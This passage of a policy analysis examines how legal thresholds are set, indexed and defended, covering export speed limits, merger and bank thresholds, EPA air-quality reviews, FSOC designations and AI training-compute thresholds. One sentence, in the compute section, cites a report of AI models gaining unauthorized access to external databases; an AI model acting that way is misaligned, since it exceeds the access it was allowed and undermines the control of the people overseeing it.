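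Raising the limit as computers get faster is reasonable once nobody can control the slower ones. Keeping an unenforceable limit would have burdened honest exporters without protecting anyone. But this argument depends on facts about supply, and in 2002 the government accepted a forecast from the companies that stood to benefit. It also never gave Congress a full account of what it was giving up by raising the limit. GAO found fault with the justification for every increase it reviewed, yet the increases went ahead.

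Revising the speed limits therefore preserved the licensing system but removed most of its power to limit military computing. Advances in technology would have weakened the controls anyway, and clustering would have done so even with a perfect formula. The increase to 190,000 MTOPS is the clearest case of the government giving up control before it had to. The United States raised the limit again in 2011 under the new measure, according to an official notice quoted in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

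### From single chips to whole data centres

In October 2022 the Commerce Department limited exports of artificial intelligence chips that exceeded two thresholds, one for processing performance and one for the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia, the leading manufacturer, then sold versions in China that exceeded the first threshold but stayed below the second. A year later the department dropped the data-exchange test and relied instead on total processing performance (TPP). It also added a test of performance relative to the chip's area to cover smaller chips as well.

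A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it uses. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, and so does one that performs 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Like MTOPS, TPP measures the peak speed of hardware, not training compute.

TPP was still the measure in late 2026, but the government had also begun to apply it to groups of chips. Under a rule that took effect on November 19, exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million TPP in total, which about 750 chips that score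 16,000 each would reach.

The total can cover several data centres if they are networked to work as one. This partly fixes the weakness that GAO identified in 2000, when officials controlled each computer separately and could not account for computers that buyers linked together. The rule still depends on what exporters know about the customers of a data centre abroad. It also exempts systems that recommend products or social media posts, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes as less of a threat to national security.

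The new threshold can become outdated as the old one did. If chips get twice as fast, half as many will reach 12 million. The comment period closes in January 2027, and Morrison Foerster has advised companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how the government adds up linked sites.

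## Which review clauses keep a threshold in force?

The review clause that required the President to justify higher computer speed limits to Congress was weak. Other clauses change a threshold by formula or require an agency to reconsider it by a set date. Supporters of these clauses expect them to protect a law because opponents can no longer complain that its threshold is fixed.

### Who changes the number, and what happens if nobody does

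| Mechanism | Who changes the number | Direction | Evidence needed | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic indexation | An agency, using a fixed formula | Usually up | A published index | The formula still applies |
| Review on a fixed date | An agency, after a study | Up or down | Current science or data | The old number stays, and people may sue over the delay |
| Power to amend by regulation | An agency, when it chooses | Up or down, within any limits in the statute | Reasons that satisfy a court | The old number stays |
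| Duty to report before changing | An official, after explaining the change to the legislature | Up or down | Whatever the statute lists | The old number stays |
| Expiry unless renewed | The legislature | Up, down or no rule at all | None | The rule ends |

The last column matters most to an opponent who wants no law. If a rule expires unless the legislature renews it, that opponent only has to block the renewal bill. Under the other mechanisms, the rule stays in force unless the opponent gets a bill passed or wins in court.

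A small part of US merger law has expired in this way. The competition agencies had to report to Congress every year on how merger notification was working, but that duty ended on May 15, 2000, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. They kept publishing the report. An expiry date on an exemption has the opposite effect. If EPA's three-year exemption for biogenic carbon dioxide had simply run out, the full permit requirement would have applied.

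A power to amend a threshold by regulation achieves little if the agency doesn't use it. Congress lets the FDIC decide how large a bank must be before it needs an annual independent audit, as long as the threshold is at least $150 million. The FDIC chose $500 million in 1993 and kept that figure for 32 years. The Federal Reserve had a narrower power to raise the $50 billion bank threshold for some duties, but never used it. The European Commission has a similar power to amend the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act.

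### A merger threshold that follows the economy

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait, usually 30 days, before completing it. The size of the deal is a proxy for the harm it might do to competition. Congress originally exempted deals below roughly $10 million to $15 million. In 2000 it raised the threshold to $50 million and ordered the FTC to adjust it every year, starting in 2005, by the change in gross national product, a measure close to GDP. The FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) set the threshold at $133.9 million from February 17.

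The FTC has no discretion over the result. It multiplies each original figure by the same factor, now about 2.68, so a related threshold that was originally $200 million is now $535.5 million. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026) explains that the thresholds usually rise every year except in recessions.

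The threshold determines only which deals companies must report. The agencies can challenge a smaller merger at any time, even after it closes. The FTC once challenged an $8.9 million deal when the threshold was about $68 million, but JD Supra describes such cases as rare. According to the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, the agencies took action against 18 mergers that year, and companies had reported all but two of them.

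The best evidence that a review can loosen a law unnoticed is the increase in the merger notification threshold to $50 million, which took effect in 2001 and cut notifications by 70%. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) found that among deals that no longer needed notification, investigations fell almost to zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Companies were evidently attempting mergers they would not have risked before.

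Some merging firms also became more secretive. Lawyers warn clients that announcing an unreported merger may attract the agencies' attention, because the agencies can learn of it from the press. Wollmann later found, in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, that mergers with undisclosed terms had increased by nearly 50% relative to others by 2011.

*New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (Stapp, 2019) objected that the original study had not shown harm to competition. The criticism was fair, because a merger between rivals can also lower their costs. *How to Get Away with Merger* (Wollmann) has since answered it for one industry, kidney dialysis. The US government sets most dialysis prices, so clinics compete mainly on quality. About 4,000 clinics changed hands between 1996 and 2017, roughly half of them in deals too small to report.

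When a reported deal would have left a local market highly concentrated, the FTC made the buyer give up clinics in almost 90% of cases. It almost never did so in unreported deals, even when they created a monopoly. After unreported deals that greatly increased concentration, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86%, and their hospitalization rate rose by 4 points from 64%.

Wollmann estimates that making companies report all of these deals would have produced $2.1 billion in benefits and cost the government $10 million. His estimate leaves out the companies' own costs, but those would have canceled the benefit only if they had reached about $1 million for each clinic in an unreported deal.

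These findings concern one large increase, but they also raise a problem for yearly indexation. US consumer prices roughly tripled between 1976 and 2001, so much of the increase to $50 million only restored the threshold's original value. If Wollmann is right, inflation had been improving the law by bringing smaller deals under it, and Congress did harm by reversing that. Yearly indexation from 1976 would have prevented that improvement.

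Indexing a threshold to GDP also raises it faster than prices rise. In the decade to mid-2025, US GDP grew by 66% before adjusting for inflation, while consumer prices rose by 35%, according to the Bank Policy Institute (2025), a lobby group for large banks. A threshold that followed GDP would have risen by about 23% in real terms. This makes sense if a merger's potential harm depends on its size relative to the national economy. But if a town has only two dialysis clinics, each worth $3 million to $5 million, merging them creates a monopoly however large the economy is.

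### The FDIC's two-year adjustment

In late 2025 the FDIC adopted *Adjusting and Indexing Certain Regulatory Thresholds*, a rule that indexes many of its thresholds to consumer prices, including those for bank audits, loans to bank insiders and sales of failed banks' assets. The agency raised these thresholds on January 1, 2026, mostly to make up for past inflation. From October 2027 it will adjust most of them every two years, or sooner if prices have risen by more than 8% since the last adjustment. It will not ask for public comment on the new figures, and they will apply even if it fails to publish them.

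People convicted of crimes involving dishonesty generally need the FDIC's consent to work at a bank, but the agency exempts some minor offences. One of its tests was a maximum fine of $2,500, a figure it set in 2012. Prices had since risen by about 38%, which would bring the figure to $3,450, so one of the initial updates raised it to a rounded $3,500.

The FDIC will generally round future thresholds to two significant digits, which can noticeably change the size of an increase. Suppose prices rise by 6% by August 2027. The audit threshold, now $1 billion, would come to $1.06 billion and round up to $1.1 billion, an increase of 10%. If prices were 12% above their starting level two years later, the calculation would give $1.12 billion and the threshold would stay at $1.1 billion. The FDIC calculates every adjustment from the same starting point, so rounding errors do not accumulate.

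The FDIC will not lower a threshold when prices fall. This favours banks, but only temporarily, because the threshold will not rise again until prices pass their earlier level. The agency argued that deflation is rare and said it might reconsider the method if deflation persisted.

The starting figures loosened the rules far more than this is likely to. Doubling the audit threshold to $1 billion roughly matched three decades of inflation and reduced the number of banks covered from 1,802 to 1,024. But the FDIC also raised the threshold above which a bank and its outside accountant must assess the bank's controls over its financial reporting. That threshold went from $1 billion to $5 billion, which reduced the number of banks covered from 1,024 to 297. The $1 billion figure dated from 2005, and even thirty years of inflation would have raised it only to about $2.1 billion.

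The FDIC justified the $5 billion threshold for the controls requirement by saying it would cover about 7% of banks, as in 1993 and after the 2005 change, rather than by citing inflation. For the audit threshold, however, it had aimed to keep the number of banks covered at about 1,000, as in 1993. The total number of US banks has fallen from about 14,000 to about 4,500 since then, so keeping the same percentage exempts many more banks than keeping the same number. Keeping the controls requirement on about 600 banks, the number covered after the 2005 change, would have put the new threshold between $1 billion and $3 billion. The change looks less drastic when measured by assets, because the banks still covered hold 89% of the industry's total, compared with 86% after the 2005 change.

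In *Adjusting and Indexing Part 363 and Certain Other FDIC Regulatory Thresholds*, a memo asking the FDIC's board to approve a rule, Billingsley (2025) said that the rule updated thresholds to reflect inflation. He did not mention the fivefold increase to $5 billion, although the attached rule explained it. The FDIC had received more than 100 comment letters, mostly from community banks, which stood to benefit. One commenter warned that such adjustments could add up to deregulation.

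### Prices or economic growth?

The Bank Policy Institute supported indexing but wanted thresholds based on a bank's size or risk to rise with GDP. It noted that total bank assets had grown by 61% in a decade, almost as fast as GDP. A bank that merely keeps its share of the industry will therefore outgrow a threshold that rises only with prices, and will face stricter rules even though its importance has not changed. The Federal Reserve set the threshold for its second-strictest category of banks at $700 billion in 2019. If regulators had indexed it to GDP, that threshold would now be $969 billion.

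The FDIC rejected indexing thresholds to GDP partly because statisticians often revise GDP figures and because GDP can stagnate while prices rise. The Bank Policy Institute replied that revisions should roughly cancel out over time and that GDP outpaces prices in the long run. Both points seem right, but the second also means that indexing to GDP would exempt more banks. Over three decades, GDP rose by 299% and consumer prices by 111%.

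The FDIC's better argument was that many thresholds are meant for banks of a certain size, whatever the size of the economy. The right index depends on what the threshold is a proxy for. GDP suits the $700 billion threshold, where the worry is that a bank's failure will spread. An audit is supposed to catch bad bookkeeping, and a bank with $1 billion in assets does not need an audit any less because other banks have grown. The Bank Policy Institute would have let regulators use different indexes for different thresholds, but the FDIC preferred a single index because it was simpler.

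### Five years to review an air limit

No published index tracks how dangerous a given amount of pollution is. The Clean Air Act therefore requires EPA to review the scientific evidence for its air quality limits every five years. EPA may then tighten, loosen or keep the limits. If it misses the deadline, the old limit stays in force.

EPA has often finished its reviews late, and environmental groups have frequently sued to make it finish, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026). The fine-particle limit that industry attacked in *Whitman* followed a court order that the American Lung Association had won in 1994. A later ozone review was due in March 2013. After health and environmental groups sued, a court gave EPA until October 1, 2015, and EPA lowered the limit from 75 to 70 parts per billion that day.

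*The EPA's Dereliction of Duty*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours less regulation, argues that missed deadlines lead to "sue-and-settle" lawsuits that let environmental activists set policy. This objection would be strong if a settlement dictated the limit, but a court order that only sets a date leaves EPA free to keep the old limit.

Keeping to the schedule can also make a review less thorough. In April 2020 EPA's head, Andrew Wheeler, told the agency's science advisers that it would finish its ozone review that year without addressing many of their "more substantial or cross-cutting" comments, according to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Tracker*. EPA kept the ozone limit unchanged. That December it also kept its limits for fine particles, after disbanding a panel of specialists that had historically advised on such reviews, according to the Congressional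 Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards*.

Under a new administration, EPA reopened the fine-particle decision early, and in February 2024 it cut the annual limit from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to 9. Industry groups argued that EPA had no authority to reconsider the 2020 decision, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). After another change of administration, EPA itself asked the court to strike down the new limit. The agency said it had tightened the limit without "the rigorous stepwise process that Congress requires", in a motion quoted by the law firm Mitchell Williams. EPA was now using the review clause, which was meant to keep the limits up to date, to argue for restoring an older one.

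The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument in June 2026 and upheld the tighter limit. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which led a coalition of challengers, the court held that EPA may revise a limit more often than every five years without completing the thorough review. That ruling may also help the current administration. A lawyer at Bracewell (2026) noted that EPA had wanted to reconsider the 2024 limit and now knows it can do so early without the thorough review. EPA would still have to give a court adequate reasons for any new number.

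EPA is again behind on several reviews, but environmental groups have stopped suing over the delays because, according to Jenner & Block, they expect to dislike the results. The five-year deadline has much less force when the groups that usually enforce it would rather keep the existing limits.

### Do the clauses protect the law?

Indexation seems to keep some disputes out of court. In February 2025 the FTC began using a longer form for merger notifications, and a federal court in Texas struck it down on February 12, 2026. Five days later the new merger threshold took effect as usual. The FTC had designed the form itself, whereas Congress had prescribed how to calculate the threshold. The comparison is only suggestive, because companies also had little reason to sue over a threshold that was going up.

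Agencies are less reliable when they only promise to review a number. The Bank Policy Institute says that the Federal Reserve promised in 2015 to review the extra capital it requires from the most important global banks, and that regulators made a similar promise in 2019 about their bank categories. It says they had done neither review by September 2025. The group has an interest in higher thresholds, but it quotes both promises from the agencies' rules.

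If a threshold has no index or working review, it may be corrected in one large step when Congress happens to be passing a related law. The OCC's *Agencies Reduce Regulatory Burden for Community Banks* (2026) describes a recent example, in which a housing law raised a bank-size threshold from $3 billion to $6 billion. Well-run banks below that size can go 18 months between on-site examinations instead of 12.

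Indexing the $50 billion bank threshold would probably not have kept it in force. The US economy grew by a little over a third between 2010 and 2018, so indexing to GDP would have raised the threshold only to about $70 billion. That would have removed the complaint that the number was fixed, but not Senator Shelby's complaint that it was arbitrary.

The five-year air reviews can correct a limit that was wrong from the start, though each new decision gives opponents another chance to sue. EPA set its first annual limit for fine particles at 15 micrograms per cubic metre in 1997. The limit is now 9, despite repeated lawsuits and a 2020 decision to leave it unchanged. Indexing could not have produced that reduction, because an index does not reflect new scientific evidence about the danger.

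## What covers the cases a threshold gets wrong?

Legislators write fallback mechanisms for problems that a review clause does not solve. A review clause changes a threshold for everyone at once, so it does not help with a dangerous firm below the threshold today or a harmless one above it. Nor does it help once a court has struck the threshold down.

A law can cover dangerous cases that its threshold misses by letting officials designate a firm by name, or by requiring a licence for sales to buyers with a forbidden purpose. It can avoid overburdening harmless firms above the threshold by offering waivers, letting a firm prove that it is harmless, or making duties rise in steps so that they are light just over the line. It can also be written to survive the loss of its threshold, with either a severability clause, which tells judges to keep the rest of the law if they strike out one part,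 or a general duty that applies to everyone.

In the worked example of 1,000 firms, the threshold missed four dangerous firms and caught 44 harmless ones. Designating and examining one of the four would cost 1 million and prevent 50 million of harm. Releasing all 44 harmless firms would save 44 million, but if one dangerous firm were released with them, the harm would exceed the saving. A process for releasing firms from a low-cost duty therefore has to be very accurate to be worthwhile.

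### Designating financial firms by name

The Dodd-Frank Act set a $50 billion threshold for banks but left other financial firms to the Financial Stability Oversight Council. The council can put a nonbank firm under the Federal Reserve's supervision if two-thirds of its members, including the Treasury Secretary as chair, vote to do so. Some critics of the bank threshold wanted Congress to use the same case-by-case judgment for most banks, so the council's record is a test of their alternative.

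Judge Rosemary Collyer set out the criteria for designation in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016). A firm is eligible if at least 85% of its revenue or assets relate to financial activities. The council must then find that the firm's "material financial distress" could threaten US financial stability, or that the nature, size or mix of its activities could. Congress listed ten factors for the council to consider, including the firm's debt, its use of short-term funding, its links with other large firms and how closely regulators already supervised it.

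In its 2012 guidance, the council grouped these factors into six categories. It would use size, interconnectedness and the difficulty of replacing the firm's services to judge how much damage a failure would do. It would use leverage, liquidity risk and existing regulation to judge how vulnerable the firm was to failing.

The council reviewed firms in three stages. The first used proxy thresholds. A firm advanced if it had at least $50 billion in assets and also met one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion of debt. In the second stage, the council reviewed public and regulatory information, and it did not tell MetLife that the company had reached this stage. Firms could respond only in the third stage.

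The council designated four firms, according to the law firm Dechert's *And Then There Was One* (2017): General Electric's finance arm, GE Capital, and the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife. It designated AIG and GE Capital in July 2013, Prudential that September, and MetLife in December 2014. A plain $50 billion threshold would have covered far more firms, since the Congressional Research Service counted 43 nonbanks of that size in 2016.

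Designating even a few firms took a lot of work. The Financial Stability Oversight Council notified MetLife in July 2013 that it was under consideration, and voted 9–1 to designate it 17 months later, after meeting its representatives 12 times and receiving more than 21,000 pages from it. The Federal Reserve had not yet written the standards that MetLife would have to meet.

### Why a judge annulled MetLife's designation

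MetLife sued, and Judge Collyer annulled the designation in March 2016. She agreed that the company was eligible, and she applied the same deferential test that courts use for other agency decisions.

She first objected that the council had departed from its own guidance. It had said it would assess how vulnerable a firm was to distress, but in MetLife's case it assumed the distress and considered only the effects. An agency may change its policy if it admits the change and gives good reasons, but the council's lawyers insisted that nothing had changed.

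The council had also defined a threat as one severe enough to significantly damage the broader economy. To show that MetLife met this definition, it added up what other firms had at stake in the company without estimating how much they would lose. It refused to subtract $48.7 billion for collateral, arguing that a rushed sale of the collateral could push down prices and spread the trouble in another way. This is plausible, but the council did not quantify either effect, and Collyer wrote that "predictive judgment must be based on reasoned predictions."

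Finally, the council had deliberately ignored what designation would cost MetLife, which the company estimated at billions of dollars. Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), in which the Supreme Court faulted EPA for disregarding cost when deciding to regulate power plants.

This last ground is the most doubtful. None of the ten statutory factors mentions cost, and a group of law professors argued in an amicus brief that Collyer had misread both Dodd-Frank and Supreme Court precedent (Metzger, *Professors of Administrative Law and Financial Regulation Amicus Brief*, 2016). The appeals court never settled the question, because the case ended in January 2018 with MetLife's victory still in place (Regulation Tomorrow, *The last SIFI falls*, 2018). The council could have avoided the other two objections by following its guidance or openly revising it.

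### How the other three firms got out

In March 2016, GE Capital asked the council to release it from its designation as a systemically important financial institution (SIFI), and the council agreed that June. GE Capital had shrunk by more than half and greatly reduced its reliance on risky short-term funding, according to *The Last SIFI*, a Stanford Law Review article that opposed Prudential's later release.

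In September 2017, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) voted six to three to rescind AIG's designation as systemically important, as Turner reported in *FSOC rescinds AIG’s SIFI designation* (2017). AIG had shrunk by only about 10% since it was designated. One dissenter, in FSOC's *Views of Financial Stability Oversight Council Members*, contrasted AIG with GE Capital, which had gone through a "deliberate and extensive process of shrinking and de-risking".

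The council unanimously released Prudential, the last of the four, in October 2018. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said there was no significant risk that it could threaten financial stability, according to Insurance Journal's *Treasury Erases ‘Too-Big-to-Fail’ Label on Prudential* (2018). Prudential maintained that it had never met the standard. After GE Capital's release, the Bipartisan Policy Center had asked how much a firm needed to restructure, and the next two decisions did not make that clearer.

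### Guidance that changes with the administration

The council has repeatedly rewritten its approach, according to its latest proposal in the Federal Register. In 2019 it said it would first ask existing regulators to deal with risky activities across the industry, and would only rarely designate a firm. It also promised to weigh costs against benefits and to assess how likely the firm was to get into distress. In 2023, under a new administration, it dropped all three commitments.

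In March 2026, after another change of administration, FSOC proposed to restore the tests of cost and likelihood, which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) links to the MetLife ruling. The proposal would also require a threat of "severe damage" to the economy, a higher bar than in 2023. FSOC would tell a firm how it could avoid designation, and the firm would generally have 180 days to fix the problem, according to Lofchie's *FSOC Proposes Revised Framework for Nonbank Financial Company Designations*. In Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC*, consumer and environmental groups correctly objected that the proposal would make it harder to designate dangerous firms.

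In July the council was still working on the final version, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). By then the question was rather theoretical. The inspectors general who oversee the council reported that month, in CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), that its designations committee had not met between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The council explained that it had not selected any company for designation, and the inspectors suggested changing the charter to require meetings only when a company is under in-depth review.

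### Is judgment better than a line?

One clear advantage of case-by-case designation over a size threshold is that a firm can escape the stricter rules by becoming safer, as GE Capital did. Senator Shelby had complained that banks, which were subject to a size threshold, could not do this.

Designation has worked badly as a replacement for a threshold, though. Congress hardly has to defend a number in court, but the council had to defend its reasoning about a single company and lost. Firms also called the process opaque and inconsistent. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Once Feared on Wall Street, FSOC Is Now in Retreat* (2018), they pointed out that AIG was designated after it had shrunk, while Berkshire Hathaway and the asset manager BlackRock never were. Using judgment instead of a threshold did not remove the suspicion of arbitrariness, and it left each decision to whoever held office.

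No nonbank has been under the council's designation since October 2018. That may be appropriate, since nobody has shown that the other large nonbanks were dangerous enough to need it. The threat of designation could also have made some firms more careful. But a power that officials don't use gives little reassurance to someone who worries about risky firms outside the bank rules.

### Licences that depend on the buyer's purpose

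Export law also restricts some computers below the threshold, based on how the buyer will use them. Since the early 1990s, US exporters have generally needed a licence for even a slow computer if they know the buyer will use it to develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or certain missiles. The government has since added other uses, including work on Chinese supercomputers.

"Know" here includes being aware of a high probability, and officials can infer that awareness if an exporter deliberately avoided the facts. The Commerce Department publishes a list of warning signs, such as a customer who won't say what a product is for or who turns down routine installation and training. An exporter who notices a warning sign has to enquire before shipping. If there are none, the exporter can usually take the customer's word.

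This requires exporters to do much more than compare a computer's speed with a limit. It also makes prosecutors' work harder, because they have to prove what the exporter knew or had reason to know. They did so against the IBM subsidiary that supplied the Russian weapons laboratory. But a buyer who hides behind a trading company is much harder to catch, and a shop selling ordinary desktop computers may never learn who uses them.

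Officials can avoid the argument about knowledge by telling an exporter directly that a sale needs a licence. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to stay below the performance limits, but in April 2025 officials told the company that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, because the chips might end up in a supercomputer there. Three months later, the government told Nvidia that it would grant the licences, so officials can also withdraw this kind of protection quickly.

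The Commerce Department also keeps an Entity List of foreign buyers who need a licence for some or all US goods. It has well over a thousand names, compared with the four on the oversight council's list. An interagency committee can add a name by majority vote but needs unanimity to remove one, and Congress has exempted these decisions from ordinary review for arbitrariness. These rules help explain why officials use the list so freely, but they also mean that a company with a good case for removal gets far less help from the courts than MetLife did.

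### Who has to prove what

A waiver exempts cases that meet a condition written in advance. EPA, for example, exempts building sites with little erosive rain. A rebuttable presumption is more open-ended, because the firm can argue that it is an exception. How much that chance helps depends on who bears the burden of proof.

US courts presume that a merger is unlawful if it would create a firm with a very large market share. The companies then have to produce evidence against the presumption, but even if they do, the government still has to persuade the judge. The European Union's Digital Markets Act (2022) puts more of the burden on the company. It presumes that an online platform is a "gatekeeper", with special duties towards users and competitors, if it crosses several thresholds, including 45 million monthly users in the EU.

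The Act also requires a company's arguments to "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and it lets the European Commission disregard claims that the platform makes markets more efficient. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, argued that its high market value came mainly from its business in China, but an EU court rejected its challenge in 2024. After a five-month investigation, however, the Commission agreed not to designate Apple's iMessage or Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising services, although all four had crossed the thresholds.

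Those four services stayed free of the duties during the investigation, while ByteDance had to comply during its court case. A dangerous firm gains by prolonging the dispute if duties wait for a decision, but a harmless firm has to comply until it wins if they apply at once. Immediate duties make sense when they are light, like the examinations in the worked example, and are much harder to justify when they would force a firm to close a product.

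The Commission has also used its power to designate a service below the thresholds. In April 2024 it added Apple's iPadOS, which had slightly too few ordinary users but 11 times the required number of business users. The investigation took less than eight months. Designation seems easier when it supplements a threshold, because officials only have to explain why one case resembles those the threshold already covers. The EU's AI Act combines a threshold, a presumption and designation in a similar way.

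Regulators can avoid case-by-case decisions by making duties rise in steps, as the Federal Reserve does with its four bank categories. But every step adds another threshold to defend, and a large step still treats cases just above and just below it very differently, as in South Korea's car tax.

### When the threshold itself falls

When courts strike down part of a rule, they often keep the rest, as the Supreme Court did when it rejected EPA's greenhouse gas thresholds but left the largest plants covered. A severability clause encourages this, but it helps less when the threshold is the invalid part, because a duty on "banks above $50 billion" without the number would cover either every bank or none.

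When judges strike down part of a rule, they ask whether the rest would still work sensibly. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit threw out a whole federal rule on how broadcasters recruit staff, although the agency had said the parts were separable. The court thought the rest would be very different from any rule the agency had considered. Drafters can reduce this risk by specifying what applies if a court strikes down the threshold, such as an earlier threshold.

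A general duty can also cover cases that a threshold misses. US law requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. After Congress repealed OSHA's rule on ergonomic injuries in 2001, the agency could still cite employers under that duty, though it has seldom done so. Violations are difficult to prove without a numerical limit. In 2019 the commission that hears OSHA appeals dismissed a citation over a roofer's death because the agency had not proved that the heat that day was excessive.

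### Which mechanisms officials have used

| Mechanism | Error corrected | Main cost | Used in practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation of nonbank financial firms | Underinclusion | Long investigations and lawsuits | Four times, never since 2014 |
| Designation under the Digital Markets Act | Underinclusion | An investigation of each service | Yes, for iPadOS |
| End-use export controls | Underinclusion | Exporters must watch for warning signs; prosecutors must prove knowledge | Yes, including against IBM's subsidiary |
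| Waivers | Overinclusion | Some dangerous cases may escape | Yes, for building sites |
| Rebuttable presumption | Overinclusion | Officials must judge each claim | Yes; Apple and Microsoft won exemptions |
| Duties that rise in steps | Overinclusion and cliffs | More thresholds to defend | Yes, for large banks |
| Severability clause | Loss of the threshold | May leave a duty that covers everyone or no one | Yes, but courts sometimes reject the whole rule |
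| General duty | Loss of the threshold; underinclusion | Officials must prove the danger each time | Yes, but seldom for ergonomic injuries |

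## How have AI compute thresholds been attacked and defended?

Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have used training compute to decide which AI models need special rules. These thresholds have drawn most of the same complaints as older proxy thresholds. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill partly because it relied on compute and cost. A year later he signed a bill with the same compute threshold but much lighter duties.

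### Counting operations

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, so that its output improves. Training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), is a total for the whole process, unlike the speeds that the old export rules limited. For language models, a common estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words) takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below the 10^26 in American laws. A developer could reach 10^26 by running 20,000 chips for about 116 days if each sustained 500 trillion operations a second.

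| | US executive order (2023, revoked 2025) | EU AI Act (2024) | California SB 53 (2025) | New York RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue test | None | None | Over $500 million a year for most duties | Over $500 million a year for most duties |
| Main duties | Report training plans, security and test results to the government | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and risk summaries, report incidents | Publish a safety framework and risk summaries, report incidents |
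| Review clause | Commerce Department could redefine the threshold | Commission can amend the threshold | State agency advises the legislature every year from 2027 | State office recommends updates every year from 2028 |
| Fallback mechanism | Lower threshold of 10^23 for biological models | Designation and rebuttal | Lighter duties for smaller developers | Lighter duties for smaller developers |

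Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the law's 10^26 threshold matches the one in the 2023 order. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but three states now use its threshold.

### A threshold that firms want to stay below

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, attacked compute thresholds in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, several months before the California veto. He compared them with the Dodd-Frank bank threshold. Banks generally want to grow, so they lose business by staying below $50 billion, whereas AI developers already try to use less compute because it is an expense. A developer that finds a way to train an equally capable model with half the compute saves money and may also escape the rule.

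This means developers give up less to avoid the threshold than firms did when they stopped growing at a bank or payroll threshold. But Ball acknowledged that leading developers also want to train on a massive scale. A developer that uses its savings to train a larger model will stay above the threshold.

He thought governments would face an unattractive choice as computing became cheaper. They could raise the threshold to follow the most advanced models, but then it would cover only the largest developers, even though smaller ones would soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. Or they could leave it at 10^26 and eventually regulate much of the industry. Officials who controlled computer exports took the first option, and their limit ended up restricting very little.

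Ball wanted governments to stop using compute to trigger the regulation of models, although he would have accepted reporting requirements for the largest ones. He also wanted governments to adapt existing law, develop voluntary technical standards and publish guidance on testing. This is close to a no-law position, and the flaws of compute alone do not justify it, because they could equally support using a different trigger. Ball also based his position on the lack of obvious harm from advanced AI and on the large companies' willingness to test their own models.

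Later evidence has weakened the first of those claims. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), describes previously hypothetical risks as "serious, documented concerns" and cites models that gained unauthorized access to external databases. It calls SB 53 a critical first step. Ball served on the report's advisory group, though that doesn't mean he endorses its conclusions.

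### What Newsom wanted instead

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have needed safeguards before training began, including a way to shut the model down completely, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

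In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a key question was whether a law should depend on a model's cost and computations or on its actual risks. He objected that the bill covered too little, because smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous, and too much, because it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He also warned that regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

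Newsom wanted the law to consider whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He also wanted it to be based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing, and to keep pace with them. He supported regulation, calling for safety protocols and enforceable penalties, and said he disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve". But his veto left California without a law on the most advanced models for another year.

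The message did not explain how officials would find out a model's actual risks without first choosing which models to examine. SB 1047 also partly met his demand for adaptability. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, one version let a state body reset the compute figure from 2027. That version also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. It would still not have covered a cheap, specialized model trained from scratch.

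Newsom's concern about small models is a reason to add them to the law, but it doesn't by itself justify leaving large ones out. His argument about a false sense of security does count against a law that covers only large models, but he offered no evidence that people would become less careful.

### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler had published a general defence of compute thresholds earlier in 2024. They argued that compute is measurable, that developers know it before release, and that outsiders can check it. A compute threshold also spares small firms, because large amounts of compute are expensive. They recommended using compute as a first filter and other evidence to decide what a developer must do about a particular model.

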